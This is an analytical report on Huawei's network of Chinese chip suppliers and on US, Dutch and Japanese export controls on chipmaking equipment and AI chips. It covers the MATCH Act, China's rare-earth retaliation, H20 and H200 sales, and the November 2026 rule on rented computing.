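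The evidence about factories is weaker. *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* (Tsai and Li) relays a South Korean media claim, based on unnamed industry insiders, that Huawei controls seven companies with 11 fabs, at least five of which can make chips below 7 nm. Those five include plants of SwaySure, which makes memory, although memory makers do not normally use that scale to describe their processes. They also include SiEn, which was only testing a 14 nm process in late 2024, according to Nikkei Asia. The number of fabs may be about right, but the claimed processes sound more like ambitions than current production.

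The table separates formal ownership from other signs of a connection.

| Company | Work | Owner or main investor | Other evidence of a link to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiSilicon | Chip design | Huawei | Huawei acknowledges it |
| PXW | Logic chips | Shenzhen state fund | A former Huawei executive founded it |
| PST (formerly Pengxinxu) | Logic chips, mainly for phones | Shenzhen state fund | Press reports, US Entity List |
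| SwaySure | DRAM | Shenzhen state fund | Industry sources describe Huawei's support; US Entity List |
| SiEn | Chips for connected devices | Qingdao city government | Sources report a Huawei task force; US Entity List |
| SJ Semiconductor | Packaging | Founded by SMIC and JCET | An executive reports a HiSilicon task force |
| SiCarrier | Chipmaking tools | Shenzhen state fund | Began in a Huawei-affiliated laboratory; US Entity List |
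| Qiyunfang | Design software | SiCarrier | Press reports |
| Zhuhai Cornerstone | Photoresist and chemicals | Shenzhen state fund and Huawei, reportedly | US Entity List |
| Winscene | Photoresist | Huawei holds a stake | – |

The reports about staff come mostly from Nikkei Asia's interviews. Industry managers said that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers who had worked at TSMC, Intel and two American toolmakers, and sent them to its production partners, where they attend technical meetings and help solve problems. At SJ Semiconductor, they worked on packaging for AI processors. People briefed on the matter put SJ Semiconductor's peak capacity at about a tenth of TSMC's. This involvement can matter more than a 2% stake, but outsiders cannot check it in a company register.

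Huawei told the Financial Times that it had no connection with SiCarrier or SwaySure, according to Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper. TechRadar reports that Huawei also denies operating a network of fabs behind state-owned fronts. The denials could be true in a narrow sense, because a city government can own a factory that Huawei's engineers help to run.

In October 2024 the leaders of the US House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) asked the Commerce Department to act against SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn. Their letter cites Bloomberg's reporting, but it also relies on two pages from Chinese forum and question-and-answer sites as evidence of SwaySure's ties to Huawei.

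Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) named those three companies, SiCarrier, Zhuhai Cornerstone and five others as posing "a significant risk of contributing" to Huawei's efforts to make advanced chips in China. To list a company, officials need reasonable cause to believe that it poses a risk, and the rule does not state that Huawei owns or controls any of the ten. TechRadar therefore goes too far in treating the listings as close to official confirmation of a single network.

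### SiCarrier and the Shenzhen state fund

SiCarrier is the most ambitious company in the network. It began in 2021 as a spin-off from a Huawei-affiliated laboratory, with money from Shenzhen, where Huawei is based. Tom's Hardware's *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full-spectrum of chipmaking equipment* names Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a city-backed fund, as its main investor. *Innovation under Pressure* (Triolo, 2026) says the city controls SiCarrier through this fund and other state investors. SiCarrier owns half of Yuliangsheng, the developer of immersion scanners.

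SiCarrier's 2025 catalogue offered dozens of machines for deposition, etching, measurement and testing, though Tom's Hardware could not determine whether customers could order all of them. The company claims to have machines in most of China's advanced fabs, at least for trials. An executive at a large rival told Triolo that, as far as he knew, neither SMIC nor Hua Hong had adopted them for production, and called reports of SiCarrier's huge order book "wildly exaggerated".

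In October 2025 SiCarrier's subsidiary Qiyunfang presented two design software products as entirely its own technology. Triolo writes that they were for designing circuit boards, so they filled none of the gaps in China's chip design tools. SiCarrier has since added a more useful program, which helps engineers make chips easier to test. Industry observers told Triolo that HiSilicon had designed it. If so, HiSilicon is supplying technology to a company that Huawei says it has no connection with.

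According to Tsai and Li, the Shenzhen fund also owns PXW, PST and SwaySure outright. They note that Bloomberg described Huawei as a co-investor in these companies, but if the fund holds all the shares, Huawei's contribution would have to take another form. Under this arrangement, the city pays for buildings and machines that may never earn a profit, while Huawei can supply engineers and future orders. The arrangement also keeps Huawei's name off the factories. PXW could buy American equipment until the US added it to the Entity List in 2022, and its sister companies could do so for two more years.

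The total is uncertain. *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a MERICS study (Hmaidi, 2024), cites reports of 215 billion yuan ($30 billion) from Shenzhen and the central government since 2021, for Huawei's own fabs and those of other companies. TechRadar attributes the same $30 billion figure to the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, so both figures probably come from the same source.

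Hmaidi concluded in 2024 that Huawei had become the "integrator" of a national team and was growing more like Samsung. Later evidence supports the description of Huawei as an integrator better than the comparison with Samsung. Samsung can move money and engineers between divisions it owns, whereas Huawei has to work with city governments that want a return on their investment.

### Why SMIC is a partner

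SMIC still makes most of Huawei's advanced chips, but Huawei does not own it. SMIC is a listed company with large state shareholders. The national chip fund became its third-largest shareholder in June 2026 (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). SMIC also works for Huawei's competitors, and in late 2025 it gave some capacity to Biren, Moore Threads and other Chinese designers.

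Huawei nevertheless gets many of the benefits of owning SMIC. Triolo reports that the central government pressed SMIC to devote most of its advanced capacity to Huawei and that SMIC gave in. SMIC also lent engineers to help Huawei develop its own manufacturing, according to TechPowerUp, a hardware news site. SMIC may therefore be training a competitor. Some industry observers expect Huawei to move most of its advanced production to Shenzhen if the fabs there reach commercial scale.

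Chinese officials disagree about how much of the industry Huawei should lead. In Triolo's account, the state planning agency and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang support Huawei's leading role, while the industry ministry worries that Huawei has too much influence. The ministry oversees the national chip fund, which is SMIC's third-largest shareholder. Much of Triolo's account comes from unnamed people in the industry, some of whom compete with Huawei.

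### Whether the breadth helps Huawei

Coordination is the clearest benefit. A designer that knows its suppliers' weaknesses can design around them, as Huawei did with the smaller dies of the Ascend 950. Engineers who work with several suppliers can also carry solutions from one to another. A former TSMC executive told Nikkei Asia that Huawei's move from TSMC to Chinese foundries helped those foundries gain experience faster.

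Guaranteed orders help new suppliers through the years when few other customers will try their products. 3Peak, an analogue chip company in which Hubble invested in 2019, disclosed that one unnamed client had turned it from a struggling start-up into a profitable business in just over a year. Kharon's evidence suggests that the client was Huawei. Western companies also use large orders to help new suppliers, but they can usually choose between suppliers whose products already work.

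The network also makes Huawei harder to sanction. In September 2026, Huawei said that its newest phone chip contained no American-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). The claim does not cover the machines used to make the chip. Still, a ban on selling components to Huawei can do little further damage to such a product, and Washington has to find and list the suppliers one at a time.

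It is unclear how far this self-sufficiency will go. Reports often say that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has a plan for 2,000 companies to make China's chip supply 70% self-sufficient by 2028. Kharon cites Chinese state media for the plan. Triolo traces it to an unofficial summary that circulated after a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025, and notes that the official newspaper's account of the meeting does not mention it.

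Working across so many layers is expensive. Huawei spent 164.7 billion yuan ($22.7 billion) on research and development in 2023, over 23% of its revenue. In 2024 its net profit fell by 28%, and it lost about 400 million yuan in the final quarter. TrendForce cites a Nikkei report that chip development may have contributed to the loss. Huawei does not publish its chip spending, and it also spends heavily on cars, phones and software, so these figures don't show how much of the decline came from the supply chain.

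Martijn Rasser of the research firm Datenna told Nikkei Asia that Huawei's yields made its advanced chips uneconomical. That matters less to Huawei because it has state support and, without access to TSMC, may have no other way to get such chips.

Huawei's network also repeats work that other Chinese companies already do. SiCarrier develops etching and deposition machines, though AMEC and Naura are well ahead in both. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) describes plans for a state-backed memory plant in Shenzhen with SwaySure, while CXMT is still struggling with HBM. If two companies split production equally and learn nothing from each other, each has half the cumulative output of a single producer. At the learning rate that Irwin and Klenow found, its unit costs are 25% higher. Huawei's travelling engineers probably reduce this extra cost, and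 a second producer is useful if sanctions or an accident stop the first.

Outside customers would do more to lower the cost, but Huawei's breadth discourages them. Cambricon, for example, would have to show its future designs to a foundry that works closely with Huawei, Cambricon's largest competitor. TSMC's founders promised to avoid this conflict of interest, and Samsung has faced it for years. Triolo says domestic firms also accuse Huawei of unfair competition and of poaching their engineers. He was struck that censors did not remove a post accusing SiCarrier and the Shenzhen government of hype.

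Huawei's history suggests that it expanded into more layers mainly out of necessity. It has long tried to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and it was designing chips well before the sanctions. But until 2019 it bought its most advanced manufacturing and memory from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, as its Western competitors did. Hubble, SiCarrier and the Shenzhen fabs all came later.

The new fabs have not yet replaced SMIC. In February 2026 Triolo expected them to struggle with a 14 nm process before moving to 7 nm, and PXW to have limited 7 nm capacity by the end of the year. He also reported that they use some ASML scanners shipped in 2023 and 2024. The House committee's letter said the plants linked to Huawei still relied on a lot of American equipment, so controls on chipmaking machines can affect them regardless of who owns them.

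## Export controls on chipmaking machines

The fabs in Huawei's network, like SMIC's, depend on machines from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Each country's government decides what its companies may sell to China. A fab that cannot buy an etching machine from Lam Research in California may be able to buy one from Tokyo Electron, so American controls achieve little unless the other two governments adopt similar ones. The United States has mostly won their agreement through negotiation. A bill before Congress since April 2026 would instead give them a deadline for adopting such controls.

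### How the three sets of rules developed

No EUV machine is known to have gone to China legally. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of one at the last minute, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), an article from the Dutch technology news site IO+. Chinese chipmakers turned to immersion DUV machines, which they could still buy freely.

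On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a licence requirement for supplying American equipment to any Chinese fab that made logic chips on a 16/14 nm process or finer, DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also needed a licence to support such a fab, even if they worked for a foreign firm. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and American toolmakers withdrew engineers from YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory.

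Japan and the Netherlands followed with their own controls in 2023. Japan requires licences to export 23 types of equipment. Its rules do not name China, but licences are easy to get only for exports to 42 friendly countries. The Dutch rules covered ASML's newer immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i onwards.

Washington also wanted to keep older immersion scanners out of advanced fabs, partly by changing a number in a formula. American rules already covered scanners that could print features of 45 nm or finer, as calculated with a version of the Rayleigh criterion. With the official k₁ factor of 0.35, an immersion scanner had a calculated resolution of 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or 50 nm, which put it just outside the control. In October 2023 BIS lowered the factor to 0.25, the physical limit, and the figure for the same machine fell to 36 nm. BIS also claimed authority over such machines if they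 contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese fab, unless the exporting country had its own control. The Dutch government introduced its own control in September 2024 and took over the licensing.

| In force from | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | No EUV machines for China |
| October 2022 | United States | Licences for equipment and American staff at advanced fabs |
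| July 2023 | Japan | Licences for 23 types of equipment |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | Licences for the NXT:2000i and later immersion scanners |
| November 2023 | United States | Claim over older immersion scanners bound for advanced fabs |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Licences for the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i |
| December 2024 | United States | Controls on 24 more types of equipment and 140 more names on the Entity List |

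The American export controls of December 2024 included a new foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. The rule exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. The exemption let the United States avoid a legal fight with both governments, but it also let Dutch and Japanese companies keep selling some machines that the US Bureau of Industry and Security would have stopped.

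### The immersion machines China may still buy

A Chinese fab that does not make advanced chips may still buy the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i if the Dutch government grants a licence. Most dry DUV machines, which print coarser patterns, do not need a licence.

The permitted and forbidden immersion models print equally fine lines because they use the same wavelength and aperture. The Dutch rules of 2023 distinguish them by overlay accuracy, with the boundary at 1.5 nm between layers that the same machine prints with the same wafer holder. ASML specifies 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i and 1.6 nm for the NXT:1980i.

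A difference of 0.2 nm is small compared with the roughly 5 nm that SMIC can tolerate when it cuts its finest wires. The older model would probably give somewhat lower yields and need more careful tuning, but a fab could use it for the same multi-patterned layers. The main legal obstacle to using an NXT:1980i for 7 nm chips is therefore the restriction on its destination.

### Why a ban on named fabs is weaker

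Licensing officials have to know what a fab makes to decide whether it may have a scanner. The same machine can print 28 nm chips for cars or, with extra steps, 7 nm chips for AI, and its owner can switch between them after delivery. A new company has no record to check, and the Shenzhen fabs linked to Huawei could buy American equipment until BIS listed them. SMIC is now licensing its processes to Hua Hong, so officials will have more fabs to watch.

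Even a single site can complicate export controls. In 2024, the research firm SemiAnalysis described two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers. The restrictions on advanced fabs applied to only one of the buildings.

To comply with a ban on a country, an exporter mostly has to know where the machine is going. Someone could still resell a scanner through a third country, but scanners are much harder to smuggle than processors.

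The disadvantage of a country-wide ban is that it also affects Chinese factories that make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, as well as foreign companies with fabs in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi. If such fabs are exempted, officials must again determine who owns a fab, though this is easier for a few large foreign companies than for dozens of new Chinese ones.

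In September 2025, BIS automatically extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed companies. This "affiliates rule" would have covered many subsidiaries without naming them, but the United States suspended it about six weeks later in a deal with China.

### Installed machines and stockpiles

A ban on new sales limits the growth of Chinese production but does not reduce existing capacity. @lithos_graphein, the pseudonymous lithography engineer, estimates that China has about 350 ASML immersion scanners. A higher figure in circulation, about 1,400, covers ASML systems of all kinds, including dry lithography machines and measuring tools, most of which are of little use for the finest layers of an advanced chip.

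Many of the immersion scanners must be fairly new. IO+ reports that Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. At the engineer's valuation of about $71 million per scanner, $13 billion would buy roughly 180 immersion scanners, or half the fleet. The true number is lower because some of the money was spent on dry machines.

Chinese companies bought machines partly to get ahead of further restrictions. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). If the stockpiles last that long, a sales ban starting in 2027 would not slow these two companies until about 2030. SMIC may have less in reserve because it needs more scanner time per wafer as it adds patterning steps.

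### What servicing involves

Stockpiled scanners still need servicing once a fab installs them, so a government can affect Chinese production sooner by stopping servicing than by stopping sales. Servicing includes spare parts, calibration and software. The parts that wear out include the chamber that produces the laser light and the components that hold the water under the lens. To calibrate a scanner, engineers print test patterns, measure where they land, and adjust the optics and wafer stages to correct the drift. ASML's software helps them find faults and calculate these corrections.

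A neglected scanner gradually becomes less accurate and breaks down more often. IO+ puts the time before Chinese yields start to suffer at 12 to 18 months, without explaining how anyone arrived at the estimate. The output of good dies is proportional to uptime × yield, so the two problems multiply. If uptime fell from 90% to 75% and yield from 40% to 30%, a fab would get

(75 ÷ 90) × (30 ÷ 40) = 62.5%

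of its previous output. These numbers are only an illustration. A fab could limit the damage by using its best machines for the finest layers and taking others apart for spares, at the cost of some capacity.

Two earlier withdrawals of American engineers had very different results. After the United States put the Chinese memory company Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in October 2018, American toolmakers recalled their staff, and the company's plans for mass production collapsed within months. YMTC lost American support in October 2022, yet by 2023 it was selling flash memory with 232 layers, among the most advanced in the world at the time. Jinhua was still preparing for production, whereas YMTC had experienced engineers and a working factory. SMIC is more like YMTC. But neither Jinhua nor YMTC completely lost ASML's support, and etching machines, which matter most for flash memory, are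 easier for Chinese companies to maintain or replace than scanners.

### The MATCH Act in the defence bill

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would extend American control over sales and servicing. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate on 2 April 2026. Its sponsors include the Republicans Pete Ricketts and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, and the Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer.

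On 8 December 2026, the House and Senate released separate drafts of the annual defence bill, both containing the same version of the MATCH Act (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). Congress passes a defence bill every year, so lawmakers often attach other measures to it. The House draft also covers water projects and forests (US House of Representatives, 2026, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). Two other measures in the drafts, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, concern finished AI chips.

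The main terms of the MATCH Act text are:

- **Deadline.** Allied governments have 150 days to match American controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. After that, the United States applies its own rules to their companies' machines.
- **Servicing.** Companies need a licence to service equipment at Chinese chip factories.
- **Exemption.** The rules do not apply to factories in China that belong to non-Chinese companies.
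- **Expiry.** The rules end after five years.

If the bill became law before the end of 2026, the 150 days would run out in May 2027. After that, the exemption that the Netherlands and Japan received in December 2024 would protect them only if they had adopted the American list.

This version is milder than earlier ones. The original bill would have ended servicing of the machines already in China, and the engineer wrote in November that the Senate version still would. Under a licence requirement, officials could allow repairs at a fab that makes chips for cars and refuse them at SMIC's most advanced plants. Chris McGuire, a former White House official under President Biden, told Reuters that the text would still stop exports of several critical advanced tools that China can buy today (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).

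As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on these drafts, though a House vote was possible that week. The House had passed an earlier defence bill, not the December text, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Just before the drafts came out, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the MATCH Act too broad and said it might have to wait until the following year (IO+, 2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*), but the leaders who wrote the drafts still included it. Both chambers must still pass the same bill before the president can sign it.

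### The dispute between allies

The bill's sponsors think allied companies are supplying the machines used to make China's AI chips. IO+ reports that FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, considers DUV lithography easier to control than any other chokepoint in the Chinese AI industry. The evidence on multi-patterning supports their basic point, since SMIC could not make Huawei's current processors without immersion scanners. Bringing allied rules in line with American ones would also help American toolmakers, which lose orders when Japanese or Dutch competitors are allowed to sell equipment that they cannot.

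The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington deciding what ASML can sell. It told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do any business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He travelled to Washington on 9 December to lobby against the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on export restrictions through consultation.

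The Netherlands accepts export controls in principle, and has kept EUV machines out of China for seven years and restricted immersion machines for three, but it prefers to judge exports case by case. Prime Minister Rob Jetten considers the act unnecessary because of the rules already in place, as ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) reports. That argument is weaker, since Huawei has continued to produce advanced chips under those rules. Critics of the bill make a better point when they call Washington inconsistent for asking ASML to give up Chinese sales while letting Nvidia sell some advanced chips there in return for a share of the proceeds.

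ASML also opposes the act. Boero (2026), in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act*, reports that the company fears knock-on effects across the whole chip industry. ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the curbs could backfire and lead China to retaliate.

Estimates of what ASML would lose differ because they cover different things. Servicing in China is usually said to bring in $1–1.5 billion, while total Chinese sales at risk could reach $9 billion. The research firm Morningstar put the threatened sales at €5–7 billion. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, reportedly said a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, which would be €4.6–4.9 billion of the company's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. That is several times the usual figure for servicing, so his estimate probably includes lost machine sales.

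Morningstar added that ASML could sell most of these machines elsewhere. This seems right for the next few years, because fabs outside China cannot get enough scanners. A sales ban would therefore increase their supply. ASML would find it harder to replace lost servicing income, because the machines that need servicing are in China.

Beijing rejects the export controls altogether. In July, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains served nobody's interest (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). He called on the United States to respect market economics and free trade. China's appeal to free trade is selective, because it also uses export licences for political ends. It has also prepared a legal response. Under decrees it adopted in 2026, a foreign company risks severe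 punishment if it breaks a contract because of another country's sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by refusing to service a Chinese customer's scanner because of the MATCH Act, or American law by servicing it without a licence.

### Would ending service hand China the machines?

The engineer @lithos_graphein makes the most detailed technical case against a servicing ban, comparing the ban to leaving 350 advanced bombers in China. The engineer expects the toolmaker Aishengna to take over the scanners, copy their parts and collect their operating data, and predicts an "irreversible catastrophe" for Washington because China could then expand chip production without any Western technology. Dutch politicians have similarly warned that the United States could undermine the technological lead it wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging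 US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

Chinese fabs already have ASML scanners and could take one apart today, but a fab that did so would risk losing ASML's support for all its scanners. A complete servicing ban would remove this deterrent. It would also give Chinese toolmakers paying customers for repairs and spare parts, which is a more realistic way to learn the business than building a whole scanner first.

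Access to the machines would still not give China everything it needs. An engineer could measure a Zeiss lens and still not know how to make one. The data would be harder to get than the parts because it is hidden even from the fabs, so Aishengna would first have to break into ASML's software or replace it. As the machines drifted out of adjustment, the data would also come from scanners that performed worse and worse.

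The sponsors reply that China will learn from the machines in any case. Moolenaar told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing "will inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out of the market. Chinese lithography projects have reused parts from foreign equipment, even while ASML was still servicing its machines in China. But Moolenaar's prediction, even if correct, is not a reason for Washington to speed up the process.

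Much of the disagreement is about timing. Yields might fall within 18 months, while a Chinese company would probably need many years to turn what it learned into a competitive scanner. Someone who thinks the next few years of AI development will be decisive could reasonably accept that trade-off. The engineer, who expects China's current chips to become obsolete anyway, sees no reason to hurry.

The engineer's scenario is less likely under the December text than under a complete ban, because officials could license enough servicing to keep ASML's staff in Chinese fabs. They could, for example, allow basic maintenance but refuse upgrades. That would reduce the risk of copying, but it would also lower China's output less than a complete ban would.

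### Rare earths and other materials

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over materials. It dominates rare earth refining and produces nearly all primary gallium, which chipmakers use in power and radio components. Other countries have mines, but new refineries take years to build. Rare earths therefore fit the definition of a chokepoint about as well as lithography machines do, though other countries should find it easier to build a refinery than an EUV scanner.

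In July 2023, China first used gallium and germanium to respond to controls on chipmaking machines. It announced that exports of the two metals would require licences, three days after the Dutch government published its rules on immersion scanners. China banned exports of both metals to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after the American package on equipment and memory. Neither measure led Washington to withdraw its controls. Users need fairly small amounts of the metals, and some could draw on stocks or buy through other countries.

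Restrictions on rare earths had more effect. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began to require export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford had to stop production at a plant in Chicago. Under the trade agreement that followed, the United States reversed its restrictions on chip design software.

In the second case, which concerned chipmaking machines more directly, China announced controls on five more rare earths on 9 October 2025, ten days after BIS introduced its affiliates rule. It also claimed authority over some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, a rule closely resembling the American claims over foreign machines. China would individually review licence applications connected with chips of 14 nm or finer, or with the equipment to make them. Presidents Trump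 and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and both governments agreed to suspend their new rules for a year.

The United States therefore gave up a measure that would have made its Entity List much harder to evade. It kept the older controls on advanced fabs, and the Dutch ban on EUV machines stayed in place. These cases suggest that Beijing can use rare earths to stop or reverse a new restriction, but they are not evidence that it can remove an established one.

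IO+ reports that observers expect China to restrict exports of more raw materials to both Europe and the United States if the MATCH Act passes. The Netherlands could then suffer retaliation for a law it opposed. The act would also change what Washington can offer in a negotiation. The affiliates rule was a regulation, so the administration could suspend it by itself, but a president can suspend a law only if Congress has given him that power. Servicing licences would be easier to offer as concessions, because the December text lets officials decide on each one.

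## Export controls on finished AI chips and rented computing

Controls on chipmaking machines take years to affect how much computing power China has. Controls on finished chips work faster, because a data centre can put an Nvidia server to use within weeks of delivery, but they are easier to get around. Chinese companies have bought weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules and stronger ones under licence. They have also obtained chips from smugglers and rented computing time on chips in other countries.

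### Chips designed to fit the rules

The first American limits on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if it reached 4,800 on an early version of total processing performance (TPP) and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia could therefore avoid the requirement by lowering either figure. The H800, which it sold in China from 2023, was an H100 with its links to other chips slowed from 900 to 400 GB/s and its speed at AI arithmetic unchanged. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and wrote its software so that the slower links rarely delayed the computation.

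In October 2023 US officials dropped the link test and added a measure called performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in mm²

Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips that each stayed below the limit. The controls now cover a data-centre chip that meets any one of three conditions:

- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
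- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, narrowly avoided all three. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 296 × 8 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its die is as large as the H100's, at 814 mm², but Nvidia disabled most of its arithmetic units, so its density is only 2.9.

| Chip | First sold | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
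|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.3 |
| H800 | 2023 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.3 |
| H20 | 2024 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But the export rule no longer covered links between chips and had never covered memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 full-speed links and more memory bandwidth than the H100. The H20 is therefore poor for training but good for generating answers, where memory bandwidth limits speed. Huawei's Ascend 950DT offers the same 4.0 TB/s of memory bandwidth about two years later.

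### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China because of the chip's memory and link speeds. The government used an "is informed" letter, which lets officials restrict a product or a customer without changing the published rules. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China.

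By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor", citing American lawmakers' demands for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied this. In August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that the H20 was not advanced, safe or good for the environment, and that Chinese buyers were free to refuse it. The Financial Times attributed some of the hostility to a remark by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, that Chinese developers should "get addicted to the American technology stack".

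In September 2025 the regulator told large technology companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October.

### How many H200s have reached China

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. The rule that followed in January (Federal Register, 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900, while Nvidia's B200 is well over both limits.

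The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers or take foundry capacity away from them. Its total shipments of the product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Because the chips passed through the United States, the government could also collect a 25% tariff on them (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

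Under this policy, US officials approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million, so officials approved about a quarter. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added only after getting their licences.

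Far fewer chips arrived, and deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. In August Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first H200s under import permits that it grants case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. That condition is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. Putting the chips in Hong Kong might satisfy both governments, since it is outside the mainland but US export law treats it as part of China.

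The only hard figure for deliveries is a sum of money. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter to 25 October (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). Nvidia has not published the number of chips. At an assumed price of $25,000–30,000 each, it would be

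$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000–30,000 = 80,000–96,000 chips,

or about a tenth of the number approved. The true figure is lower if the sum includes networking equipment or complete servers. AMD's deliveries would come on top, but the approvals cover both companies.

Kress added that Nvidia had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. She gave no reason. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). The January rule remains in force, so Nvidia could presumably start shipping again if both governments agreed.

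### Renting chips in other countries

Chinese companies could use AI chips without importing them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US officials decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network is not an export. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese AI company that could not legally buy them.

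The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. It makes the licence for a chip depend on who will use the chip, rather than redefining renting as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use it to supply "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS reviews the applications case by case.

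"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. For H100-class chips, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758,

or about 95 servers with eight chips each. Newer chips reach the limit sooner. Nvidia's B300 scores between 54,000 and 60,000 because it is so fast at 4-bit arithmetic, so 200–220 of them are enough, or about three racks.

This is tiny compared with the clusters that leading laboratories use, but still useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of V3, its model from late 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. 758 chips of the same speed would take about five months to do this. Without a licence, a Chinese company could therefore rent enough computing power to repeat a leading Chinese training run from two years earlier, though not the many experiments that preceded it.

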